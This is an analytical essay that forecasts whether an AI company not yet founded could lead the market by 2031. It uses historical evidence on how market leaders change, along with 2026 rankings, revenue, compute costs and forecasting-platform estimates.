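Leaders change about twice as often in a market's first decade as later, and both cases of a newcomer taking the lead come from windows that start in that decade. If the browser market is dated from 1990, the newcomer rate in young markets rises from 2% to 5%. Chatbots became a mass market in late 2022, so the first row is the better comparison for a forecast starting at the end of 2026.

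Among markets more than ten years old, the leader changed only in personal computers, mobile phones, disk drives and browsers. In most of these, customers can switch brands without giving up much. Someone who replaces a Compaq computer with a Dell can keep the same programs, and someone who replaces a Nokia phone with a Samsung can call the same people. By contrast, changing operating systems may mean buying new software, and leaving a social network means leaving friends behind. Search is an exception, since switching is easy but Google has led for more than twenty years. Google has protected its position partly by paying other companies to make it the default, spending $26.3 billion on this in 2021.

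### The browser comparison takes too long

Axios based its forecast about AI companies on the browser wars, because Google, the eventual winner, did not exist in 1996 or 1997. But Google did not take the lead until 2012, about fifteen years later. Netscape led at the end of 1996, and five years later the leader was Microsoft, which was then 26 years old. Google released its Chrome browser in 2008, and Chrome took four more years to overtake Microsoft's Internet Explorer worldwide.

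By 2012 Google was no longer a newcomer. It was fourteen years old, had taken in about $38 billion in revenue the year before, and could advertise Chrome on one of the most visited pages on the web. Microsoft had earlier won the browser market in a similar way, by including Internet Explorer with Windows. Axios acknowledges that such shifts take a long time, and adds that winning mattered less by the time Chrome arrived, because phone apps had taken over part of the browser's role.

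Netscape is the better example of a fast newcomer in browsers. Its founders, one of whom had helped write Mosaic, started the company in April 1994, and it led the browser market within about a year. But Microsoft had overtaken it by the end of 1998. A forecaster who predicted in December 1993 that a company not yet founded would lead the market in five years would have been wrong, even though such a company led for about three of those years.

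Google took the lead in search more quickly, and kept it. At the end of 1997, Yahoo was the most popular place to search the web. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in September 1998 to develop a method they had worked on at Stanford University, which ranked a page by the links to it from other pages and gave more weight to links from important pages. According to one firm that tracked web traffic, Google was well ahead of Yahoo worldwide by 2002.

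It helped Google that users could change search engines by typing a different address, and that the company needed only about $25 million from its first large round of investment in 1999. Yahoo, then the leader, also underestimated how important search would become. In 2000 it hired Google to supply its search results, which gave Google publicity and practice until Yahoo replaced them with its own results in 2004.

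Facebook's rise took about as long. Mark Zuckerberg launched it in February 2004 for students at Harvard, and it passed MySpace in worldwide visitors in 2008. Friendster, the leader at the end of 2003, had opened to the public only that year. Google and Facebook both overtook very young companies, in markets where the product was free to use and cheap to build.

### How long would leaders last by chance?

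Whether a 23% rate of change is high or low depends on what the rate would be if companies had no lasting advantages. *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate* (Sutton, 2004) calculates a benchmark for that case and compares it with records from 1974 to 1999 for 45 narrowly defined industries in Japan, from margarine and beer to photocopiers and pocket calculators. Japan was useful because mergers were rare, and only one in the data involved leading firms.

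The benchmark relies on a regularity in the data. A larger company's market share moves more from year to year, and the variance of the change grows in proportion to the share itself. If m is the share in percentage points, the square root of m therefore has yearly changes of about the same typical size, σ (sigma), whatever the company's size. The gap between the leader and the runner-up can then be written as

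g = (√m₁ − √m₂) / (√2 σ)

If neither company has an advantage, g rises and falls like a random walk with a typical step of one per year. A standard approximation for the chance that the runner-up catches up within t years is

2 × [1 − Φ(g / √t)]

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution, or bell curve, that lies below a given value. Suppose the leader has 36% of the market, the runner-up has 25%, and σ is 0.3, a number chosen for illustration. The square roots are 6 and 5, so g is about 2.4. The runner-up then has a 29% chance of catching up within five years and a 54% chance within fifteen. If the shares are 49% and 9%, its chance within five years is practically zero.

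Starting from the fifth year of the data, the runner-up overtook the leader within five years in 9 of the 45 industries (20%), compared with the 8.2 predicted by Sutton's benchmark. After fifteen years the count had reached 11, compared with a prediction of 14.7. Chance could explain this shortfall, but the count also tended to be lower than predicted with other starting years, in two of four cases by more than chance would easily explain. A second test covered 18 industries in which the two companies had drawn level early enough to see what happened next. In five of them, the companies changed places in the second half of the remaining years, whereas equal companies would have done so in about nine.

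The published article, Sutton (2007), also concluded that leaders in at least some industries last longer than the benchmark predicts. Some leaders therefore seem to have an extra advantage, but most long spells in first place need no special explanation. The five-year rate of 20% is close to the 23% in the ten computing markets, though the industries, the country and most of the years differ.

No new entrant overtook the leader in any of the 45 industries during the period. Most of these industries were well established by 1974, so they resemble the older computing markets, where no newcomer took the lead in any window either.

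Market shares shifted much more in some of the 45 industries than in others. Cash register technology changed quickly, and successive companies gained and lost large shares as electronic machines and then computer networks replaced the old registers. Margarine makers also introduced new products constantly, but rivals copied every success immediately, and market shares hardly moved. In pocket calculators, the top two companies both invested heavily in new products and pulled ahead of everyone else. Sutton found no easily measured feature of an industry that would have predicted these differences. Fast technical progress alone is therefore a poor reason to expect a new leader.

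### Being first, being early and being new

People who expect newcomers to win often point out that the first company in a market rarely ends up on top. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, tested this with historical records. Earlier studies had mostly asked surviving companies whether they had been pioneers. This left out pioneers that had failed, and successful companies could easily report by mistake that they had been first. Golder and Tellis instead looked for reports written while each market was developing. They covered 50 product categories and calculated success rates for 36 of them.

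"Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?" found that 47% of pioneers had failed, meaning that they no longer sold the product under the original brand, and only 11% still led their markets. Among the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for just five years. In personal computers, MITS sold the first product in 1975, and IBM, which led the market in 1990, entered in 1981. Apple, which many people think of as the pioneer, entered after MITS and alongside dozens of other companies.

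Early leaders, which Golder and Tellis define as the companies with the largest share when a market starts to grow quickly, did much better than pioneers. Of these early leaders, 53% still led and only 8% had failed. Even in the postwar categories, 44% still led. Golder and Tellis suggest that early leaders did well because they recognised a large opportunity and committed the money to develop it. The outlook for today's leading AI companies therefore depends heavily on whether they are more like pioneers or early leaders. The high revenue of several AI companies suggests that the market is already growing quickly, which would make early leaders the better comparison.

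Most of the companies that now lead these markets were existing companies that had moved into a new line of business, not start-ups. On average, the current leaders entered 20 years after the pioneer. In the sample of 17 recent consumer products, the leaders in 1990 included IBM in personal computers, General Electric in dishwashers and Sharp in fax machines, all of which were decades old when they entered. In laundry detergent, the study counts Dreft as a pioneer that lost its lead to Tide, but no company was displaced because Procter & Gamble owned both brands.

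### Newcomers often begin in a neighbouring market

IBM led in mainframes for so long because its customers had built up years of software and training around its machines. *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1999) studied thirty years of the industry and argued that the important competition was between platforms rather than companies. A platform is a set of compatible hardware and software that many buyers and suppliers rely on. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, let customers move to a larger machine without rewriting their programs, as did its successors. A rival therefore had to offer enough to make up for the software and training that customers would lose by switching.

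Burroughs, Univac, NCR and Honeywell all sold their own incompatible platforms to compete with IBM. According to supplementary notes by Bresnahan and Greenstein, NCR did well in retail and some banking uses, Honeywell and Univac sold to the US government, and Control Data made machines for scientific calculation. None of these companies replaced IBM in general business computing.

Successful challengers first served customers who had little use for a mainframe. Digital Equipment's minicomputers were popular with scientists and engineers, and personal computers appealed to individuals and small businesses. Newcomers needed few resources to enter these markets. Steve Wozniak designed the first Apple computer in a matter of weeks, and Dan Bricklin wrote the first spreadsheet program for the Apple II within a few months. As these machines improved, they could do some of the work of larger computers.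 Bresnahan and Greenstein call this pattern indirect entry.

The main count misses cases of displacement in which a company keeps its lead but its market becomes less important. Digital Equipment did not lose first place in minicomputers before 1988, but networks of cheaper machines later took over most of the market, and Compaq bought the company in 1998. Windows still leads on desktop computers, but Android phones and tablets passed it in total web use in 2017.

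Indirect entry is slow, however. The first personal computers went on sale in 1975, and networks of them became a serious threat to larger business computers only around 1990. Microsoft first passed IBM in stock market value in January 1993, nearly eighteen years after its founding. If a new AI company followed the same path, for example by starting with robots and later moving into general-purpose AI, it would probably need more than five years to displace the leaders.

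Control of a platform can also pass to a supplier. IBM bought the processor for its 1981 personal computer from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. IBM continued to coordinate improvements for some years and for a time owned 13% of Intel, but other manufacturers could buy the same parts. IBM stayed ahead in sales for about a decade while Intel and Microsoft gained control of the most valuable components. By contrast, nobody coordinated the earlier CP/M operating system. When floppy disks became smaller, manufacturers chose different formats, so customers had to find a copy of each program that their machine could read.

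Established companies can see such a threat coming and still respond badly. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) examines IBM's entry into personal computers and Microsoft's into browsers. It argues that an old business and a new one inside the same company can interfere with each other because both depend on shared assets, such as the company's reputation and customer relationships, but may need to use them differently. Putting the new business in a separate division doesn't remove the conflict if both businesses still need those assets.

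### When does a new technique unseat the leader?

A new technique is most dangerous to a leading company when it makes the company's experience useless. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson made this argument in *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986), a history of cement making, airlines and minicomputers. Existing companies introduced most of the breakthroughs that built on what they already knew, while companies new to the industry introduced most of those that required different skills.

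By this standard, the proposed successors to language models would affect today's leaders very differently. LeCun's JEPA still relies on deep learning, large data sets and the same chips, so an established laboratory could use much of its experience. The brain-like method that Byrnes expects might make most of that experience irrelevant, but of the proposed successors, it has the least evidence that it will arrive by 2031.

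Experience can mislead a company even when a new product has almost the same parts as the old one. In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied the machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The basic components changed gradually, but the way they worked together changed several times, and each time a different company led. Cobilt had 44% of sales in the first generation, Canon 67% in the second, Perkin-Elmer 78% in the third, GCA 55% in the fourth and Nikon 70% in the fifth.

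Kasper, one of the early manufacturers, examined Canon's new machine and dismissed it as a copy of its own. Kasper's engineers recognised the parts but missed how much better Canon's design controlled the small gap between pattern and wafer. The case is strong evidence that a modest-looking design change can displace a leading company. It is much weaker evidence that newcomers can do so, because Canon, Perkin-Elmer and Nikon were all decades old when they took the lead. New techniques let different companies take the lead, but those companies usually already had money, customers and experience in optics.

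Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School gave a different explanation in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). He argued that leaders can fail because they listen to their best customers. His main example was the disk drive, which shrank from 14 inches across to 8, then 5.25, then 3.5. In 1981 a typical 8-inch drive stored 60 megabytes at about $50 per megabyte, while a 5.25-inch drive stored 10 megabytes at about $200 per megabyte. Minicomputer makers had no reason to want the smaller drive, but desktop computer makers did because it was smaller, lighter and cheaper per drive. It then improved until it was good enough for minicomputers too.

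Christensen called this disruptive innovation. A disruptive product is worse by the standards of the main customers, but it suits a new or less demanding group and improves quickly. A sustaining innovation improves a product for a company's existing customers, and established companies usually win with such improvements. In his account, start-ups led the move to smaller disk drives, and many leaders in the older size responded too late.

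Mitsuru Igami later tried to measure why established companies were slower. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017) used data on disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to build an economic model of the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. It compared three possible influences. Established companies had a reason to wait because new drives would take sales from their old ones, but they also had a reason to move early because doing so could keep rivals out. Development costs could also differ between old and new companies.

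Igami found that established companies had lower development costs than entrants and a strong reason to get ahead of them. But new drives would take sales from the companies' old ones, and this explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between the two groups. This suggests that the leaders were able to make the new product but had less to gain from it. In AI, this effect would depend on the company. A laboratory that sells answers may lose little by changing the technique that produces them, whereas a company with another profitable business may lose more if the new product takes sales from that business.

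Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* (2025) applied Christensen's distinction between sustaining and disruptive innovations to five large technology companies. It judged AI to be sustaining for Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft's cloud business, though AI could disrupt Microsoft's office software. It considered Google the clearest case of disruption, because chatbots might replace searches that bring in advertising revenue. These are one analyst's judgements, but they suggest that a new technology can threaten one large company and help another. The article adds that Microsoft missed the move to mobile phones, built a cloud business instead, and was well placed when AI arrived.

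### How well does disruption theory fit its own examples?

The historian Jill Lepore made the best-known criticism of Christensen in her 2014 New Yorker article *The Disruption Machine*. In a passage reproduced by e-Literate, she objected that his book consisted of "handpicked case studies" and did not meet the usual conditions for historical proof. She also disputed his account of the disk drive industry, in which Seagate suffered because it was slow to sell 3.5-inch drives. Seagate's sales doubled between 1989 and 1990, and it was the largest company in the industry when Christensen's book came out.

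Christensen and Lepore partly describe different things. Christensen looked at which companies led in each new size of drive, and start-ups did very well by that measure. Conner Peripherals, for example, was an early leader in 3.5-inch drives. Lepore looked at which companies survived and grew over a longer period. Seagate, the established company, trailed Conner early on but bought it in 1996. Both measures matter for a forecast with a fixed end date, because a newcomer has to reach first place and still hold it on that date.

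Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory more widely in 2015, using 77 examples of disruption from books by Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor. They surveyed and interviewed 79 industry experts about whether each example had four features that the theory describes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Debating Disruptive Innovation*.

| Feature | Cases that had it |
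|---|---|
| The leaders were steadily improving their product | 53 of 77 |
| The product had become better than customers needed | 17 of 77 |
| The leaders had the ability to respond | A little over 60% |
| A disruptive entrant displaced the leaders | A little over 60% |
| All four | 7 of 77 |

The first two counts come from Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015), and the others from *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a later account of the same research. The second feature was missing most often. In air travel and surgery, for example, the experts did not think improvements had ever gone beyond what ordinary customers wanted. In other cases the leaders could do little about the threat, as when email took business from postal services.

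The total of 9% may make the theory look weaker than it is. Digitopoly notes that King and Baatartogtokh read the theory very literally, and a case had to pass all four tests to count. If the four features were unrelated, only about 6% of cases would have all of them. For the question of whether leaders lose their place, only the fourth row matters. In almost 40% of the cases, a disruptive entrant did not displace the leaders, even though Christensen and Raynor chose these cases to illustrate disruption.

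### What happens when only famous cases count

Counting only famous upsets makes newcomers look far more successful than they are. Take the three five-year periods that began just before Netscape, Google and Facebook were founded. A newcomer led the market at the end of two of them, or 67%. Including every five-year period in browsers, search and social networks lowers the share to two out of 72, or 3%, and including all ten markets lowers it to 0.5%.

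Golder and Tellis show the same effect with pioneers. In a sample of seven products deliberately chosen for their famous pioneers, such as Xerox and Polaroid, 29% of the pioneers still led. In the sample of 17 recent products chosen by fixed criteria, only 6% did. Some of the famous pioneers had not been first. Xerox entered the copier market in 1959, nine years after 3M, when about 30 companies were already making copying machines.

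The choice of which markets to study can also make leaders look safer than they are. In 1983 the trade magazine Advertising Age reported that 19 of 25 brands that had led their markets in 1923 were still first. People often cited the list, which included Coca-Cola, Gillette and Campbell's soup, as evidence that leadership lasts. But Golder and Tellis point out that the brands came from selected categories with unusually stable market shares.

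The ten computing markets are not a random sample either. They include the three best-known victories by young companies on the web, but leave out markets such as personal computer processors, where Intel has led for decades. A broader list would probably lower the newcomer rate. However, the count begins only once a market has a clear leader, so including markets that a start-up won before that point could raise the rate.

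## Could the leading AI company of 2031 be one that does not exist today?

A company founded after 2026 could lead AI by the end of 2031, but it would have to rise about as fast as the quickest newcomers so far and spend much more. OpenAI had the best language model about four and a half years after its founding, and Anthropic ranked first on a major index after about three. Neither had to overtake a rival spending almost $10 billion a quarter on computing.

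### Who leads now?

Two independent indices, which each combine many tests into one score per model, differ slightly on which company leads. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in November 2026, with 65 points, on the index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are tied, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026).

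| Measure | Leader in early December 2026 | Nearest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, Artificial Analysis | Anthropic, 65 | OpenAI, about 62 |
| Best model, Epoch AI | Anthropic and OpenAI, about 174 each | |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, $17 billion | OpenAI, about $10 billion |
| Users | OpenAI, 1.2 billion a week | Google, 1 billion a month |
| Value, among companies that mainly develop AI models | Anthropic, $1.66 trillion | OpenAI, $1.25 trillion |

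Anthropic only recently overtook OpenAI in revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $5.7 billion and Anthropic about $4.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion (*Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch*, 2026). These figures favour Anthropic somewhat, because Anthropic counts the full value of certain sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales (Financial Express, *Anthropic vs OpenAI*). They also leave out Google, which sells much of its AI to businesses as part of other products, so no separate figure shows how much it earns from AI (Pejic, 2026, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*).

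Vinod Khosla, whose firm was OpenAI's first venture capital investor, argues that the number of tokens a company processes is a better guide to long-term leadership than revenue. He says OpenAI has cut its prices and is gaining share by that measure, but he would profit if investors agreed with him.

The user figures are also hard to compare. OpenAI's 1.2 billion is its own count of weekly users (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*). Google counts anyone who opens the Gemini app once a month, a looser standard, but leaves out the AI answers in its search engine, which have more than a billion monthly users (林 (2026), *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*). Visits to chatbot websites are easier to compare, though they exclude phone apps. In October 2026, ChatGPT had 55.7% of these visits, Gemini 24.2% and Claude 11.5%.

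Four smaller competitors, DeepSeek, Grok, Copilot and Perplexity, together had 8.1% of visits in September, down from 11.4% a year earlier, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026).

OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation comes from a private funding round that Deutscher (2026) describes in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, whereas Anthropic's figure is its stock market value. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was already worth more than $3 trillion in 2025. It would almost certainly lead if we compared whole companies, but most of its value came from businesses older than chatbots.

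### Seventeen lead changes among three companies

First place on Epoch AI's index has changed often. OpenAI's GPT-4 held it longest, for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the end of June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks (The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*).

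These figures are for models, and the leading company changes much less often than the leading model. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI held the record from August 2025 until early June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. OpenAI replaced its own leading model several times in those ten months, and each replacement counted as a change in the figures.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have held every record since GPT-4. Among other companies, Elon Musk's xAI came closest in July 2025, when its Grok 4 scored 147.1, the same as OpenAI's o3. Meta's Muse Spark came within about three points of the record in April 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max came within about eight a month later.

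Many of the changes are also too small to mean much. In June 2026 Epoch announced that Claude Fable 5 had passed GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, as ProPakistani reported. A later edition of the scores had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Each model's uncertainty range is more than ten points wide, so the two were effectively tied.

The indices can disagree by more than that. In September 2026, Epoch's index put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That month, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it five points behind. A newcomer could therefore be first on one index and third on another when a forecast is resolved.

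Business customers have learned from frequent changes in the lead not to tie themselves to one supplier. Several told Axios, for *AI's endless game of thrones*, that they avoid long commitments so that they can switch. A new company with a clearly better model could probably win customers quickly. But it would need that model first, and so far the lead has only moved among companies that were already competing.

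### Running the forecast backwards

The table shows, for two dates in each year from 2010 to 2021, whether the company that led AI five years later already existed. No common index covers the years before 2023, so the earlier entries are judgements based on landmark results, such as AlphaGo in 2015 and Google's language models BERT and T5 in 2018 and 2019.

| Starting year | Leader five years later, end of June | Leader five years later, end of December | Did it exist at the start? |
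|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Google | Google | Yes |
| 2011 | Google | Google | Yes |
| 2012 | Google | Google | Yes |
| 2013 | Google | Google | Yes |
| 2014 | Google | Google | Yes |
| 2015 | OpenAI (GPT-3) | OpenAI (GPT-3) | June: no. December: yes, by about three weeks |
| 2016 | OpenAI | OpenAI or Google | Yes |
| 2017 | Google or OpenAI | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes |
| 2018 | OpenAI (GPT-4) | OpenAI (GPT-4) | Yes |
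| 2019 | Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | OpenAI (o1) | June: no. December: yes |
| 2020 | OpenAI (o3) | OpenAI (GPT-5.2 Pro) | Yes |
| 2021 | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5) | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), so far | Yes, by less than a year |

Newcomers lead in two cases out of twelve (17%) with June dates, but in none with December dates. The difference comes only from the choice of month. OpenAI began in December 2015 and published GPT-3 in May 2020, so the eventual leader did not yet exist in the summer of 2015 but did by New Year. Anthropic began in early 2021 and led Epoch's index for parts of 2024, but OpenAI led again by the end of that year.

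Counting every possible starting day gives a fairer figure. Because of GPT-3, OpenAI counts as a newcomer for starting dates in about six months of 2015, and Anthropic's periods in first place add about four months of 2019. That is roughly 10 months out of 144, or 7%, which is well above the rate of about 0.5% in the ten computing markets examined earlier and above the 2% in those markets' first decades. But the 7% comes from only two companies, and both rose while the field was still small.

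No AI company has come to lead in revenue within five years of its founding. OpenAI was almost seven when ChatGPT made it the biggest seller of AI models, and Anthropic was just over five when it passed OpenAI. No company that young has led in users either, because ChatGPT has been the most used chatbot from the beginning.

DeepMind is harder to classify. It started in London in 2010 and built AlphaGo within about five years, but Google had already bought it in 2014. A subsidiary doesn't count as a newcomer, so the table lists only Google. If the test were where the leading research team came from rather than who owns it, DeepMind might count as a third success.

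### How OpenAI gained from Google's transformer

OpenAI is the best precedent for a newcomer that wins with a new technique, although it did not invent the technique. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, when OpenAI was 18 months old and working on many things, including robots and video games. Radical Ventures, an investor in new AI companies, recounts that OpenAI then committed to making transformers larger, an unproven approach. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on AlexNet and neural translation, believed that a big enough network with enough data would beat smaller, more carefully designed systems. OpenAI released its first GPT model a year after Google's paper.

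Google invented transformers and used them in translation and search. By 2021 it also had a conversational model, LaMDA, but kept it from the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A little over two years later, by the end of March 2025, Google ranked first on Epoch's index, where its Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to have overtaken OpenAI's o1, the longtime leader.

So OpenAI could build on a published method, with researchers who had trained elsewhere. From 2019 it also had money and computers from Microsoft. A company founded in 2027 could also hire experienced people and rent computers, but it would be less likely to find the leading laboratories' best methods in a public paper, because those laboratories now disclose much less about how their models work.

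### From founding to the frontier

Five companies founded since 2015 have taken first place on a well-known ranking or come close to it.

| Company | Founded | Model that reached the frontier | Time taken | How high it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 4 years 5 months | Best general language model |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Claude 3 Opus, early 2024 | About 3 years | First on Epoch's index |
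| Moonshot | March 2023 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3 years 4 months | First on a test of web coding |
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 2 years 4 months | Level with the record on Epoch's index |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | R1, January 2025 | 1 year 6 months | Close to OpenAI's o1, but not first |

Time alone doesn't rule out a newcomer. A company founded on 1 January 2027 would have five years until the deadline. To reach first place by then, a company moving at OpenAI's pace would have to start by the end of July 2027. At Anthropic's pace it could start as late as the end of 2028, and at xAI's as late as August 2029.

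Staying near the top has been harder than getting there. Nine months after Grok 4 equalled the record, xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9 on Epoch's index, nine points below the best model at the time. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released the same month, was more than eleven points behind. A newcomer that peaked in 2030 and then fell back similarly would not satisfy the company claim, which depends on who is first on the last day of 2031.

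The table also leaves out the companies that failed. Inflection, founded in 2022, raised more than $1.3 billion but lost most of its staff to Microsoft within about two years. Amazon hired the founders of Adept, which also started in 2022. Dozens of other laboratories have never had a model near the top. The times in the table show how fast a successful newcomer can move, but not how often newcomers succeed.

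### The cost of entry

OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years from OpenAI's founding to the release of ChatGPT, according to Radical Ventures. In November 2026, Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion from its stock market listing and a private sale of shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). By Radical Ventures' figures, more than 40 new laboratories together had raised about a third of that amount in three years.

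Most of the money goes on computing. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026 and has promised to spend about $900 billion more, roughly half of it before the end of 2030, according to finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026). OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026)). Pejic argues that spending more often directly improves a model, which makes access to capital a strong defence against rivals.

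These sums overstate what a newcomer would need, because much of the money goes to answering customers' questions, an expense that a company without customers doesn't have. Heavy spending also doesn't guarantee a leading model. Meta and xAI have both spent heavily and still trail the three leaders.

Catching up with an earlier model can also take surprisingly little compute. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, though it labels that figure speculative. DeepSeek's V3.2, released five months later, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as many, and scored only half a point lower. DeepSeek could draw on published methods and on what others had shown to be possible. But by the time V3.2 came out, the record was more than six points higher, and within two weeks the gap had grown to eight. Following at a distance takes far less compute than leading, but a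 newcomer would have to lead for the company claim to be true.

New laboratories can rent data centres instead of building them, which removes another obstacle. Reflection AI, founded in 2024, pays $150 million a month for space in a data centre owned by SpaceX, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. The lease gives Reflection AI quick access to chips but no guarantee of keeping them. Radical Ventures thinks computing capacity guaranteed for several years is now scarcer than capital, and that laboratories that secure it could outpace better-funded rivals.

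Experienced staff are easier to get. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 founders of new laboratories who came from DeepMind alone. Anthropic began when seven people left OpenAI, and senior researchers are still leaving established laboratories. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most prominent engineers, left after 27 years to start Discovery Loop in August 2026.

Anthropic's revenue shows how quickly a company can grow once it has a model people want. It earned $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A newcomer with a leading model by 2029 might have time to lead in revenue by 2031, but it would have to grow that fast against competitors that are now far larger than those Anthropic faced in 2023.

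### What forecasters expect of new laboratories

Public forecasts on this subject sound more favourable to newcomers than they are, because they use looser definitions than the claim that the leading AI company of 2031 does not exist today. Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) asks how many labs will become leading labs within two years of their founding. With 24 forecasters, the forecast gave a 48.9% chance to none or one and 36.4% to two or three. Another count, with 33 forecasters, reversed the order, with 44.9% for two or three and 40.8% for none or one.

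On those figures, there is a 51% to 59% chance of at least two new leading laboratories. But several laboratories can be "leading" at once, and the question opened in May 2024, so companies founded between then and the end of 2026 could count. Forecasters on a related Metaculus question, *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (2023), by dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, expected six frontier laboratories, and joining a group of that size is much easier than leading it.

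Manifold's question *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* stood at 90% in April 2025. A lab qualifies by placing first, tying for first or coming a clear second. But "new" means only that the lab isn't on a fixed list: OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Google, Meta, "Mixtral" (a model from the French company Mistral), xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. A trader pointed out that the list omitted Alibaba, founded in 1999, and several other established developers. The question's creator added Nvidia and then closed the list.

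Early in 2025 another trader asked whether DeepSeek's R1 qualified, and the creator called it "definitely a candidate". The 90% was therefore largely a bet on companies that already existed, and the bet would win if one of them reached at least second place.

The forecasting company FutureSearch has produced the most detailed estimates. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* estimates when each of six recent laboratories will first have a frontier model. All six have a lot of money or famous founders, and they include LeCun's AMI Labs and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence. A laboratory that releases its models qualifies when one of them ranks in the top five on a recognised index. A laboratory that doesn't, such as Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, qualifies when credible reporting and independent experts place its model in the same class.

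| Laboratory | Founded | Median date for a frontier model | 10th to 90th percentile | Founding to median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 6.8 years |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 7.6 years |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 6.9 years |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Late 2025 | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | About 11 years |
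| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 11.4 years |
| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | About 13.5 years |

These laboratories all exist already, so none of them could be a new company that leads in 2031. They are still a useful guide to how a well-funded company founded in 2027 might do. If it took seven years to reach the top five, like the fastest in the table, it would get there in 2034.

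The early end of each range is the date by which the laboratory has a 10% chance of having a frontier model, and it falls about three to five years after the laboratory's founding. Interpolating between the published dates gives each laboratory roughly a 10% to 30% chance within five years.

A company can be in the top five and still be far behind the leader. On Artificial Analysis' index in November 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held all of the top five places, and fifth place was eight points below first. If a newcomer in the top five had a one in five chance of being first on the closing day, the 10% to 30% chance of a newcomer being in the top five would imply a 2% to 6% chance of a newcomer being first. The one in five is only an illustration and is probably too high, since new companies tend to enter near the bottom of the group.

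The laboratories that have released models are also far behind. In October 2026, Thinking Machines' best model scored 26 on that index and Reflection's first model scored 30, when fifth place required 54. Safe Superintelligence has released nothing. It has about 50 staff and has raised about $8 billion, less than Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter.

FutureSearch also sees a high risk that an established company will buy one of these laboratories before it reaches the frontier. This is one reason four of the ranges end in "never".

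### If AI improves itself

FutureSearch's article goes further than the dates in the table and predicts that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before any of the new laboratories has "anything serious". The prediction depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A company slightly ahead would have slightly better automated researchers, so its lead would keep growing. FutureSearch helped write the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and expects superhuman abilities around 2031.

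It seems too strong to say, as this view implies, that anyone who invests in a new laboratory must believe language models will stop improving fairly soon. Venture investors often back long shots, and they could also profit if a larger company bought the laboratory.

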